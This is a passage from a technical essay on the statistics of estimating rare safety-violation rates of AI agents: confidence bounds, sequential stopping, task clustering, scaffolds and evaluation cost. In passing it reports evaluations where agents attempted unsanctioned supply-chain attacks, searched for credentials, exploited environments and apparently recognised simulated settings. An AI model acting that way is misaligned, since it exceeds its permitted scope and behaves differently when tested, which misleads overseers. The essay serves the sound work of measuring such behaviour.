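The formula's normal approximation is poor when either model has only a handful of violations, but an exact test is simple when both models have the same number of runs. If they share the same small violation rate, each violation is equally likely to come from either model. The probability that six violations all come from model A is then (1/2)^6, or 3.1% after doubling for a two-sided test. With five violations it is 6.3%, above the 5% threshold. Zero violations therefore show an improvement only if the other model had at least six in the same number of runs. AISI's 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 would fit a single violation in about 300 runs, so it gives no reason to rank that model below Opus 5.5, which had none.

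Running both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. They measured success rates, but the arithmetic is the same for violations. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between passes. Drawing new tasks independently for each pass would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points, because the score would also vary with the tasks drawn.

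Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a rise from 31% to 33% in a single pass could be noise, and they recommend a power calculation before the runs. Detecting that rise takes about 8,500 runs per agent under the formula above. With fixed tasks and a deviation of 1.0 point, four passes, or 2,000 runs per agent, are enough, but the conclusion then covers only those 500 tasks. Fixing the tasks helps less when violations are rare, unless a few tasks account for most of them.

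### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 500 runs per model. They report violation rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, but not the exact counts. A few runs are probably missing, since no whole number of violations in 500 rounds to 6.3%. The same percentages would also fit 14 and 3 violations in 48 runs of each model, a test about a tenth the size.

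With 48 runs of each model, the 95% interval for the difference of 22.9 points would be 8 to 38 points. With 500 runs of each, it is 18 to 27 points. That interval may be somewhat too narrow, because runs of the same scenario may resemble each other. But even if all five runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent observations per model, the interval would be 13 to 33 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

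The rewritten scope rules also had a clear effect, although the same study tested them on far fewer runs. One added sentence cut Astra's attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, a drop of 44 percentage points with an interval of 28 to 60. The remaining rate is much higher than the 2 in 500 that OpenAI's system card reports after a similar change of instructions, but the 49 runs used the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, and the system card used an earlier version of the evaluation.

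In the later investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, the rates were 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. With a few hundred runs, chance could easily produce changes of that size from the earlier rates. It is less certain what the difference between the models means. In 89% of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. If Astra attacked partly because it had recognised the simulation, its rate in a real exercise could be lower, and more simulated runs would only give a more precise estimate of its rate in simulation. Some runs also reached their limit before the agent had finished trying, so Souly and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds on what longer runs would show.

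OpenAI, by contrast, states that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. For one of these evaluations, a replay of past Codex tasks, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives 34 flags at severity three or higher for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, but no number of tasks for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, and each flag came from a different task, the rates would be 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. Astra's rate would then be between 31% and 70% of Sol's, with 95% confidence.

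Detecting such a difference takes about 30,000 tasks per model under the sample-size formula, so the replay was probably large enough. That size was feasible because each observation is only the final turn of a task. Both rankings may be correct, since the final turns of ordinary coding tasks are a very different population from long, failing cybersecurity exercises. The ranking can also change within a single test. Socket notes that Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

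### Stopping early

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. Evaluators are often tempted to break this assumption by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer looks clear. However, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) argues that a fixed sample size wastes computation on easy questions and leaves the answers to hard ones unreliable.

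Extending a test after each violation makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an evaluator plans 2,995 clean runs to show that a violation rate is below 0.1%. One violation occurs, so the evaluator extends the test to 4,700 runs, the number required with one violation, and would extend it to 6,300 after a second. Each of these tests, planned alone, would pass a model with a true rate of 0.1% only 5% of the time. With all three chances, the model passes 9.4% of the time. With no limit on extensions, it would eventually pass with certainty, because the number of violations fluctuates around its expected value and sooner or later falls low enough.

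While all the runs are clean, an evaluator can check the results as often as they like without raising the chance of error. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% gets a clean-run bound below 0.1% only if it completes 2,995 runs without a violation, which has a 5% chance of happening. The chance of error grows only when the evaluator continues after a violation and tests the same claim again.

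If an evaluation stops after a fixed number of violations, r, the relative standard error is about 1/√r for any small violation rate p. Waiting for 100 violations therefore gives about 10% precision without a guess at p. If the evaluation takes N runs, the simple estimate r/N tends to be too high because the last run is always a violation. For r = 5 it is about 25% too high on average, and using (r − 1)/(N − 1) instead corrects this. The evaluation takes r/p runs on average. A developer who runs out of money before the last violation has not followed the stopping rule, so they cannot use the confidence interval based on it.

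The statistician Abraham Wald published the **sequential probability ratio test** in 1945. It suits a decision between two rates, such as an acceptable 0.01% and an unacceptable 0.1%. The evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate by their probability under the acceptable rate, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the score. A violation adds ln(0.1%/0.01%) = 2.30 to the score, and a clean run subtracts 0.0009. For error rates of about 5% on each side, the model fails if the score reaches ln 19 = 2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94.

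Under the sequential test, a model with no violations passes after 3,270 runs, and each violation postpones the pass by about 2,560 runs. A model fails if it commits two violations in the first 1,844 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 6,300 for similar error rates. The sequential test takes about 4,200 runs on average if the true violation rate is 0.01% and about 2,500 if it is 0.1%. It takes longest at rates in between, averaging about 5,300 runs at 0.04%, and a single evaluation can go well past 6,300. The test gives only a pass or a fail, and an ordinary confidence interval computed at the stopping point doesn't account for the stopping rule.

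**Anytime-valid intervals.** Here the evaluator computes a new interval after every run, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore stop at any moment and for any reason. One construction starts from the likelihood of k violations in n runs, L(p) = p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), and divides its average over all rates between 0 and 1 by its value at a candidate p:

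M(p) = ∫ L(q) dq / L(p)

If p is the true rate, M(p) has expected value 1 after any number of runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M(p) ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The interval consists of every p for which M(p) is still below 20. After n clean runs the average likelihood is 1/(n + 1), so the upper limit is 1 − (20(n + 1))^(−1/n).

For 2,800 clean runs this limit is 0.39%, three times the exact two-sided limit of 0.132%. With one violation it is 0.48%, compared with an exact limit of 0.199%. The evaluator can narrow the gap for clean runs by giving some rates more weight in the average. If half the weight goes to a rate of exactly zero, the limit after 2,800 clean runs falls to 0.13%, close to the exact limit, but a single violation then raises it to 0.51%. The evaluator has to choose the weights in advance, so this weighting suits someone who expects no violations.

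AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops sampling a task or group of tasks when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing (AISI, *Optimal stopping*). Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation of 200 items with ten repetitions each. The tests used public benchmarks of exam-style questions, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, so they don't show how the tool would perform on rare violations by agents.

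A rule that stops testing once the interval reaches a given width can stop too early when events are rare. With a uniform prior, 71 clean runs are enough to narrow a 95% interval to five percentage points, but a model with a 1% violation rate has a 49% chance of producing 71 clean runs. An interval can also stop changing because no violation has occurred yet. AISI recognises this danger for capability tests, where a single rare success may be what matters, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The same safeguard would make sense for violations, but a target for relative error or the upper bound would address the problem more directly.

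### Rates too small for testing alone

None of these methods changes the basic relation between the rate and the number of runs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied it to safety-critical systems in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their main example was flight-control software, for which the aviation industry had a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees the software work for t hours should give it only about an even chance of working for another t hours. Direct evidence that software meets the aviation target would take on the order of a billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

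If an agent completes n runs without a violation, then under a uniform prior on its violation rate, the probability that the next m runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m = n, this is about one half. To be 95% sure that the next million runs will be clean, an evaluator would first need 19 million clean runs.

The usual reply is that engineers can combine tests with what they already know, such as how they built the system, what it has permission to do and how similar systems behaved. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence, including experience with earlier products, backup systems and mathematical proofs, and doubted that it could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours. It can help a good deal with less extreme claims. Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief about the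 failure rate and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any tests, that an agent's violation rate is at most one in a million, because they have removed the access it would need. They make no claim about the other 10% of probability. In the worst case, all of it falls on a rate just above the 0.01% limit they want to support, where it is hardest to rule out. Even then, about 7,500 clean runs raise the confidence that the rate is below 0.01% to 95%. Without the prior belief, they would need 30,000 clean runs by the rule of three.

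For AI agents, the disagreement is mainly about where such prior confidence could come from. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical agents need, because nobody can list all the possible failures in advance. It proposes separate checks on an agent's plan, its situation and its actions as it takes them, each with its own probability of holding. If each check holds with probability 99.9%, and nothing is known about how their failures are related, the guarantee for the whole system is only 99.7%. Someone still has to establish the 99.9% figures, and the paper lists estimating them from dependent runs as an open problem.

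The conclusion also depends more on prior confidence as the claimed rate gets smaller. In the example above, the 7,500 clean runs add almost nothing to the engineers' 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, because an agent with twice that rate would produce the same clean record 98.5% of the time.

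## Variation across tasks, seeds and scaffolds

The sample sizes so far assume independent runs. Evaluators usually collect runs in groups, for example ten seeds on each of 100 tasks, all in one scaffold. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so these 1,000 runs carry less information about other tasks than 1,000 runs of different tasks would. With a plausible amount of similarity, they are equivalent to about 270 independent runs. If none of them contains a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.3%.

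### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Whether the grouping matters depends on which tasks a claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to violation rates. If a claim covers only the 100 tasks tested, the seeds are independent draws, and 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.30% on the average rate. A claim about the population those tasks came from, as nearly all safety claims are, also has to allow for the fact that the evaluator drew only 100 of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not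 in the wider population, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, points out.

With p(t) again the violation rate on task t and p its average over the population of tasks, the intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = Var[p(t)] / [p(1 − p)]

The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if every task has the same violation rate, and 1 if the agent always violates on some tasks and never on the others. If one run of a task contains a violation, the chance that a second run does too is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the average violation rate across tasks. When violations are rare, this chance is roughly ρ.

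Suppose each of n tasks gets k runs, and a single run's outcome has variance σ². The total number of violations on one task has a variance made up of k individual variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which comes to kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Independent runs would give kσ². The ratio is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

effective number of runs = nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 10 runs per task and a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 1,000 runs are about as informative as 270 independent ones. Adding seeds helps less and less, because the effective number of runs can never exceed n/ρ, where n is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks at ρ = 0.3, that limit is about 333.

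The 1.1% bound is an approximation, because the design effect describes variances, while a bound from clean runs depends on the probability of seeing no violations. It is conservative, since the correct bound is about 0.9% even in the worst case for ρ = 0.3. In that case, about 3% of tasks carry all the risk, each with a violation rate of about 30%, and ten runs on such a task would show at least one violation 97% of the time.

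### Correlations measured on agents

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the intraclass correlation to agents. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. Most of their agents attempted each question 64 times. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. (The abstract puts the top of the FRAMES range at 0.712, but the full results include 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search.)

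Correlations of this size make confidence intervals much wider. GPT-5 answered correctly in 77.3% of 3,200 runs on FRAMES, with 64 runs on each of 50 questions. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 75.9% to 78.8%. The published interval, which accounts for the small number of questions, is 68.9% to 85.8%. With ρ = 0.496, the design effect is about 32, so the 3,200 runs provide as much information as about 99 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues also print the standard error formula for independent runs, but using it here would give an interval almost six times too narrow.

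Success on the hardest GAIA questions is the closest thing in these data to a rare event. GPT-4o solved 6.6% of them, and its correlation of 0.304 was the lowest in the study. Qwen3-235B also had a low success rate, 13% on a sample of 50 GAIA questions, but its correlation was 0.736. A low rate alone doesn't show whether the event is common on a few tasks or rare on many.

Estimates of ρ from a few runs per task also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.382 with four and 0.304 with 64. Most of this decline seems to come from the formula Mustahsan and colleagues use, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. The formula treats the variance of the observed task averages as the variance between tasks, but those averages also contain run-to-run noise. If the true value is 0.30, the formula should give about 0.40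 with four runs. Subtracting the within-task variance divided by the number of runs per task removes this error.

Data from other agents also show strong clustering. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed one collection in which 17 models attempted 134 tasks about three times each and failed in 58.2% of runs. If every run had the same chance of failing, 73% of the groups of three would have contained both a success and a failure. Only 21.9% did, which implies a ρ of about 0.7, though part of that reflects differences between models. In their data, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task could tell a randomly chosen failed run from a randomly chosen successful one up to 94.5% of the time. When both runs came from the same model on the same task, it did no better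 than chance.

All these correlations are for task success and failure. Violations could cluster more than that, for instance if only a few tasks leave an answer file within reach. They could also cluster less, if the temptation is the same in every task and the agent rarely acts on it.

### When no run contains a violation

If no run contains a violation, an evaluator cannot estimate ρ and has to assume a value. Every label is 0, so the variance between tasks and the total variance are both zero, and their ratio is undefined.

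The **beta-binomial model** turns an assumed ρ into a bound more precisely than the design effect does. It treats the task rates p(t) as draws from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, so the average rate is a/(a + b) and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all k runs of a randomly drawn task are clean is

[b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)]

Raising this to the power n gives the probability that all n tasks are clean. The upper bound is the average rate at which that probability equals 5%, with ρ held fixed. For 100 tasks with ten clean runs each, the calculation gives the following.

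| Assumed ρ | Effective runs | 95% bound, design effect | 95% bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 0.3 | 270 | 1.10% | 0.69% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.63% | 1.02% |
| 0.7 | 137 | 2.16% | 1.49% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The beta-binomial bound is lower because a beta distribution attributes some of the risk to tasks with low violation rates, where ten seeds of one task are nearly as informative as ten new tasks. This assumption about the distribution's shape cannot be tested with runs that contain no violations.

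Setting ρ = 1 counts each task once. The resulting bound, 2.95%, holds however the risk is spread, provided the tasks are a random sample from the population. Every other row of the table requires a guess about ρ.

Justifying a lower value of ρ requires other evidence. The evaluator can estimate ρ on the same tasks with an older model that commits violations, or with looser instructions that provoke them. AISI's simulated hacking exercise would allow this, since GPT-6 Astra attacked often under the original scope rules. But the estimate applies under the stricter rules only if they lower the violation rate similarly across all scenarios. If they eliminate violations in most scenarios but leave the rate unchanged in a few, ρ may be much higher than estimated.

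After finding one violation, the evaluator can repeat that task, say 20 more times. The share of repeats with a violation is a rough estimate of ρ, which is close to the chance of recurrence. The evaluator must exclude these extra runs from the estimate of the violation rate, since the task was chosen because of its violation. Until ρ has been estimated, it seems best to publish both the bound for ρ = 1 and the bound for a lower value that the evaluator can defend.

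### Repeats and new tasks

Suppose the agent can commit violations on only 1% of tasks. A sample of 100 different tasks has a 37% chance of including none of these tasks, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Running ten tasks ten times each also takes 100 runs, but the chance of missing them all rises to 90%, because repeating a task with new seeds can't reveal a violation if the agent never commits one on that task.

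This advantage of new tasks shrinks if the agent commits violations only occasionally on the risky tasks. The table gives the chance of seeing no violations.

| Violation rate on the risky 1% of tasks | 100 tasks × 1 run | 10 tasks × 10 runs | 1,000 tasks × 1 run | 100 tasks × 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 90% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 20% | 82% | 91% | 14% | 41% |
| 5% | 95% | 96% | 61% | 67% |

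ρ is about 0.05 in the bottom row, compared with 1 in the top row. With ρ that low, repeating a task is almost as useful as running a new one, because a risky task usually shows no violation on its first run and later runs may still reveal one. An evaluator who hasn't seen a violation doesn't know which row applies, which is a good reason to prefer new tasks when they cost about the same as repeats.

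### What changes between two seeds

Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated passes over the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified also show how much an agent's results vary when only the seed changes. Their 60,000 runs combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of each combination's ten passes.

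Each model was run at its recommended temperature and at zero. At zero, a model should in theory always pick the most likely token and so give the same output every time. The standard deviation between passes was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. Temperature also affected the solve rate of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote. It solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A violation rate measured at temperature zero may likewise not hold for an agent that users run at a higher setting.

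Two runs of the same task diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first differing token was the 5th at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero, both within about the first 1% of the run. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, and then the model phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

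Two runs with different seeds start from the same prompt and environment but take almost entirely different steps. Even so, outcomes cluster by task. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average with the R2E-Gym scaffold. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, five attempts would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once and 0.5% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%.

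A single choice can explain why runs of the same task differ across seeds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract records from a simulated data service that returned duplicates. The agent made an off-by-one error in the page number it requested, and it succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. It tried a different page number at some point in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. If a violation depends on one such choice, a task can have a middling violation rate across seeds even though each run's outcome looks settled once the choice is made.

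### Scaffolds and infrastructure

Changing the scaffold can shift results far more than changing the seed. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, did slightly better there (34.4%) than in nano-agent (31.4%). An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of R2E-Gym on one model and apply it to another.

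Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. They ran each model in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, once on each of 15 tasks. Switching the scaffold changed a model's average reward by up to 0.267 and also changed the ranking. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another.

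A swing of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15. Even if only those four tasks changed outcome, all in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. None of the contrasts was significant, and Zhang and colleagues present the results only as estimates. They also calculate that the scaffold accounts for 2.9% of the variance in reward and the model for 0.8%, but treat only the ordering as meaningful. Even the ordering is doubtful, because in a grid of 180 independent runs with four scaffolds and three models, chance alone would give the scaffold about 1.7% and the model about 1.1%. The much larger samples of Bjarnason and colleagues are better evidence that scaffolds matter.

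Other parts of the setup matter too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, in 18,240 runs. They varied how much information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly they prompted it to verify its answer, its time limit and the size of its model. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The remaining 46% is also an intraclass correlation, but it groups runs by configuration, so it can't be used as the correlation between runs of the same task.

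Information had the largest effect in that study, larger than time or model size, and extra time helped only agents with enough information or a capable enough model. Giving the agent a dedicated verification tool greatly changed how it verified its answer, while asking it to verify hardly did. Prompts can still strongly influence violations, since one added sentence prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

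The computing resources available to an agent can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource levels on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same model, scaffold and tasks throughout. Success was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly reduced crashes, and the difference in success could have been chance. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with approaches that had been impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten runs each, five times the memory raised success by only 1.54 percentage points.

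Counting crashed runs as clean biases the violation rate downwards. Under strict limits, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. If every crash came before any violation the run would otherwise have committed, the measured rate would be about 6% too low in relative terms, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties. The limits could affect the rate more by changing how agents approach tasks. An agent that can't install the package it wants may look for a shortcut or give up, and success rates don't show which.

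These studies measure whether agents succeed at their tasks, and success is a poor guide to how much violation rates vary. Thaman's hardened environment, for example, cut exploits by a factor of eight but hardly affected success. Thaman did not vary the scaffold. However, scaffolds determine which files an agent can reach, how often it can retry and what it must decide for itself, so violation rates may well differ between scaffolds on which an agent performs equally well.

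### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

When some runs do contain violations, an evaluator can fit the beta-binomial model and get estimates of the average rate and of ρ together. The model also gives an estimate for each task. If x of the k runs on a task contain a violation, the estimated rate for that task is

(a + x) / (a + b + k)

which lies between the task's own rate, x/k, and the average over all tasks. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Take an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.3. A task with two violations in ten runs gets an estimate of 16.4% instead of 20%, and a task with none gets 0.19% instead of zero. If ρ is only 0.05, tasks have more in common and the estimates move closer to the average, to 7.6% and 0.66%.

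Pooling data across tasks is essential when violations are rare. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that gives each benchmark item its own prior, which is a beta distribution when outcomes are right or wrong. That works for maths problems that models often solve. But if an evaluator gives each of 100 tasks a separate uniform prior, the effect is the same as adding 100 violations and 100 clean runs to the data, one of each per task. After ten clean runs on each task, the estimated violation rate is therefore 1/12, or 8.3%, both for every task and on average.

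A hierarchical model extends partial pooling to several kinds of group at once. For tasks t and scaffolds s, it could take the form

ln[p(t, s) / (1 − p(t, s))] = μ + u(t) + v(s)

where μ sets the overall level, and the task effects u(t) and scaffold effects v(s) come from normal distributions whose standard deviations the model also estimates. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a violation, which keeps every rate between 0 and 1. If the effect of a scaffold depends on the task, the model needs another term for each combination.

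The level μ describes a typical task, but the average rate across tasks can be much higher. If the typical rate is 0.01% and the task effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 0.07%, because a minority of tasks with high rates accounts for most of it.

AISI has released software for hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on question-answering benchmarks and GAIA, and recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. That may be a better summary, but it assumes a population in which the two domains count equally,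 however often users ask about each. The pooled and equally weighted rates in AISI's July incident differ for the same reason.

Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional methods are overconfident, because conventional standard errors are much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals. But this compares one standard error with a 95% interval. With more than a thousand questions per domain, the two methods agree when both report 95% intervals. For the coding questions, the conventional interval would be 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical model gives 44% to 49%.

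With little data they can disagree a lot, and then the priors matter. The examples in *HiBayES* use a prior for the standard deviation between groups that puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, so a typical group's odds would be within about 20% of the average. Thaman's hardening of the environment corresponds to a change of 2.2 on the same scale. If an evaluator used this prior for scaffolds and saw few violations, the estimates would hardly differ between scaffolds, mainly because of the prior. With no violations, the data provide little information about any of the standard deviations, and the upper bound depends on the priors just as it depended on the assumed ρ before.

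*HiBayES* treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky when violations are rare. Suppose one model has no violations in 100 runs and another has none in 10,000. The intervals for their violation rates are about 0% to 3% and 0% to 0.03%, so the models count as equivalent, although the first could have a rate 100 times as high as the second.

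NIST favours the same family of models, which it calls generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). In NIST's tests of 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, GLMMs gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. GLMMs also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set they were more consistent on each question and their scores varied more between questions. Two agents with the same violation rate could differ in the same way, and the one whose violations recur on a few tasks would be easier to fix.

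### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap avoids assumptions about the distribution of task rates. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 tested, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. All runs of a drawn task are included each time it appears. The evaluator calculates the violation rate in this sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for the correlation within tasks without an explicit estimate of ρ.

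When no violations are observed, the bootstrap fails in the same way as the textbook interval, because every resample also has a rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues use bootstrap intervals throughout their data-extraction benchmark, where two models scored zero in all 50 of their runs. A bootstrap interval computed from those scores has zero width, even though a model with a true success rate of several percent could still fail 50 times in a row.

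The bootstrap is still unreliable when there are only a few violations. Suppose 100 tasks have ten runs each, and the only violations are three on a single task. The observed rate is 0.3%. That task is absent from 37% of the resamples and appears more than three times in only about 2%, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0.9%. The exact method, applied to one risky task in 100, puts the share of risky tasks at up to 5.4%. If the agent commits violations in 30% of runs on such tasks, the overall violation rate could be as high as 1.6%. The bootstrap only resamples the tasks that the evaluator drew, so it becomes trustworthy once violations have occurred on perhaps a few dozen different tasks.

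### Reporting results from a few scaffolds

An evaluator could treat scaffolds like tasks, as a sample from a population, and estimate how much violation rates vary between them. But most evaluations use between one and four scaffolds, and a single scaffold gives no information about this variation. The table shows the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between scaffolds, as a multiple of the observed value. It assumes that scaffold effects are normally distributed and that the rate in each tested scaffold is known exactly.

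| Scaffolds tested | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, which gives a standard deviation of 20 points. With only two scaffolds, the true standard deviation could be anything from 9 points up, and the calculated upper limit is far beyond what percentages allow. More runs in the same two scaffolds would not narrow this range. Evaluators also rarely choose scaffolds at random, and tend to pick ones they wrote or ones that are popular.

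It is therefore more honest to treat the scaffolds as a fixed list and report on each. If an agent completes 750 runs without a violation in each of four scaffolds, every run on a different task, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.40% for each scaffold. For the equally weighted average of the four, it is 0.10%, the usual bound for 3,000 runs. The average is the right figure for predicting violations in deployment only if its weights match how often people use each scaffold. It can also hide a scaffold with a higher rate. If three scaffolds have a rate of zero and the fourth has 0.36%, the average is 0.09%, which is within the 0.10% bound.

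The evaluator can use the highest of the four scaffolds' upper bounds, here 0.40%, as an upper bound for the worst scaffold. This needs no correction for testing several scaffolds, because it is too low only if the worst scaffold's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The highest observed rate, however, tends to overstate the worst scaffold's true rate. If all four scaffolds have a true rate of 1% and each gets 100 runs, the highest observed rate will be about 2.1% on average. A developer who compares the worst scaffolds of two models by their observed rates may therefore mistake chance for a real difference.

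A developer that ships its agent in one scaffold mainly needs the rate for that scaffold. A developer that sells access to the model can't control which scaffold customers use, so the highest rate among the tested scaffolds is more relevant. A customer's own scaffold, with different tools and permissions, could still have a higher rate.

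## What the length and cost of runs allow an evaluation to show

Every additional task, seed or scaffold means more runs to pay for, so the budget limits how low an upper bound can go. If a run costs c and the budget is C, the evaluator can afford C/c runs. If those runs are independent and none contains a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about

3c/C

At $20 per run, $10,000 buys 500 runs and a bound of 0.6%. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs, or $600,000.

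### What long runs cost

The price of $20 is close to a published average. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents write whole programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and paid $38,904 for 2,046 runs, or about $19 each. The average hides large differences between agents. Runs with OpenAI's Codex cost $51 each, those with Anthropic's Claude Code $3.21, and those with OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several cheaper models, $2.01. (The three agents' figures add up to only 1,912 runs and $33,458, so the breakdown seems to be incomplete.)

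Longer tasks can cost more. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The average run used 27.2 million tokens. About 99.5% of all tokens were input, mostly because the scaffold sends the earlier conversation to the model again at every step. At list prices, an average run would cost about $140 with Claude Opus 4.7 ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens) and about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures ignore discounts for repeated input, which could reduce them a lot. Desai and colleagues put the cost of a full sweep in the tens of thousands of dollars. If a sweep means all 1,300 runs, the average cost per run was somewhere between $8 and $77.

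The table shows what these prices mean for an evaluation that finds no violations, assuming independent runs.

| Cost per run | Basis | Bound for $10,000 | Cost of a 0.1% bound | Cost of a 0.01% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Zhao and colleagues, OpenCode | 0.06% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| $19 | Zhao and colleagues, all agents | 0.57% | $57,000 | $570,000 |
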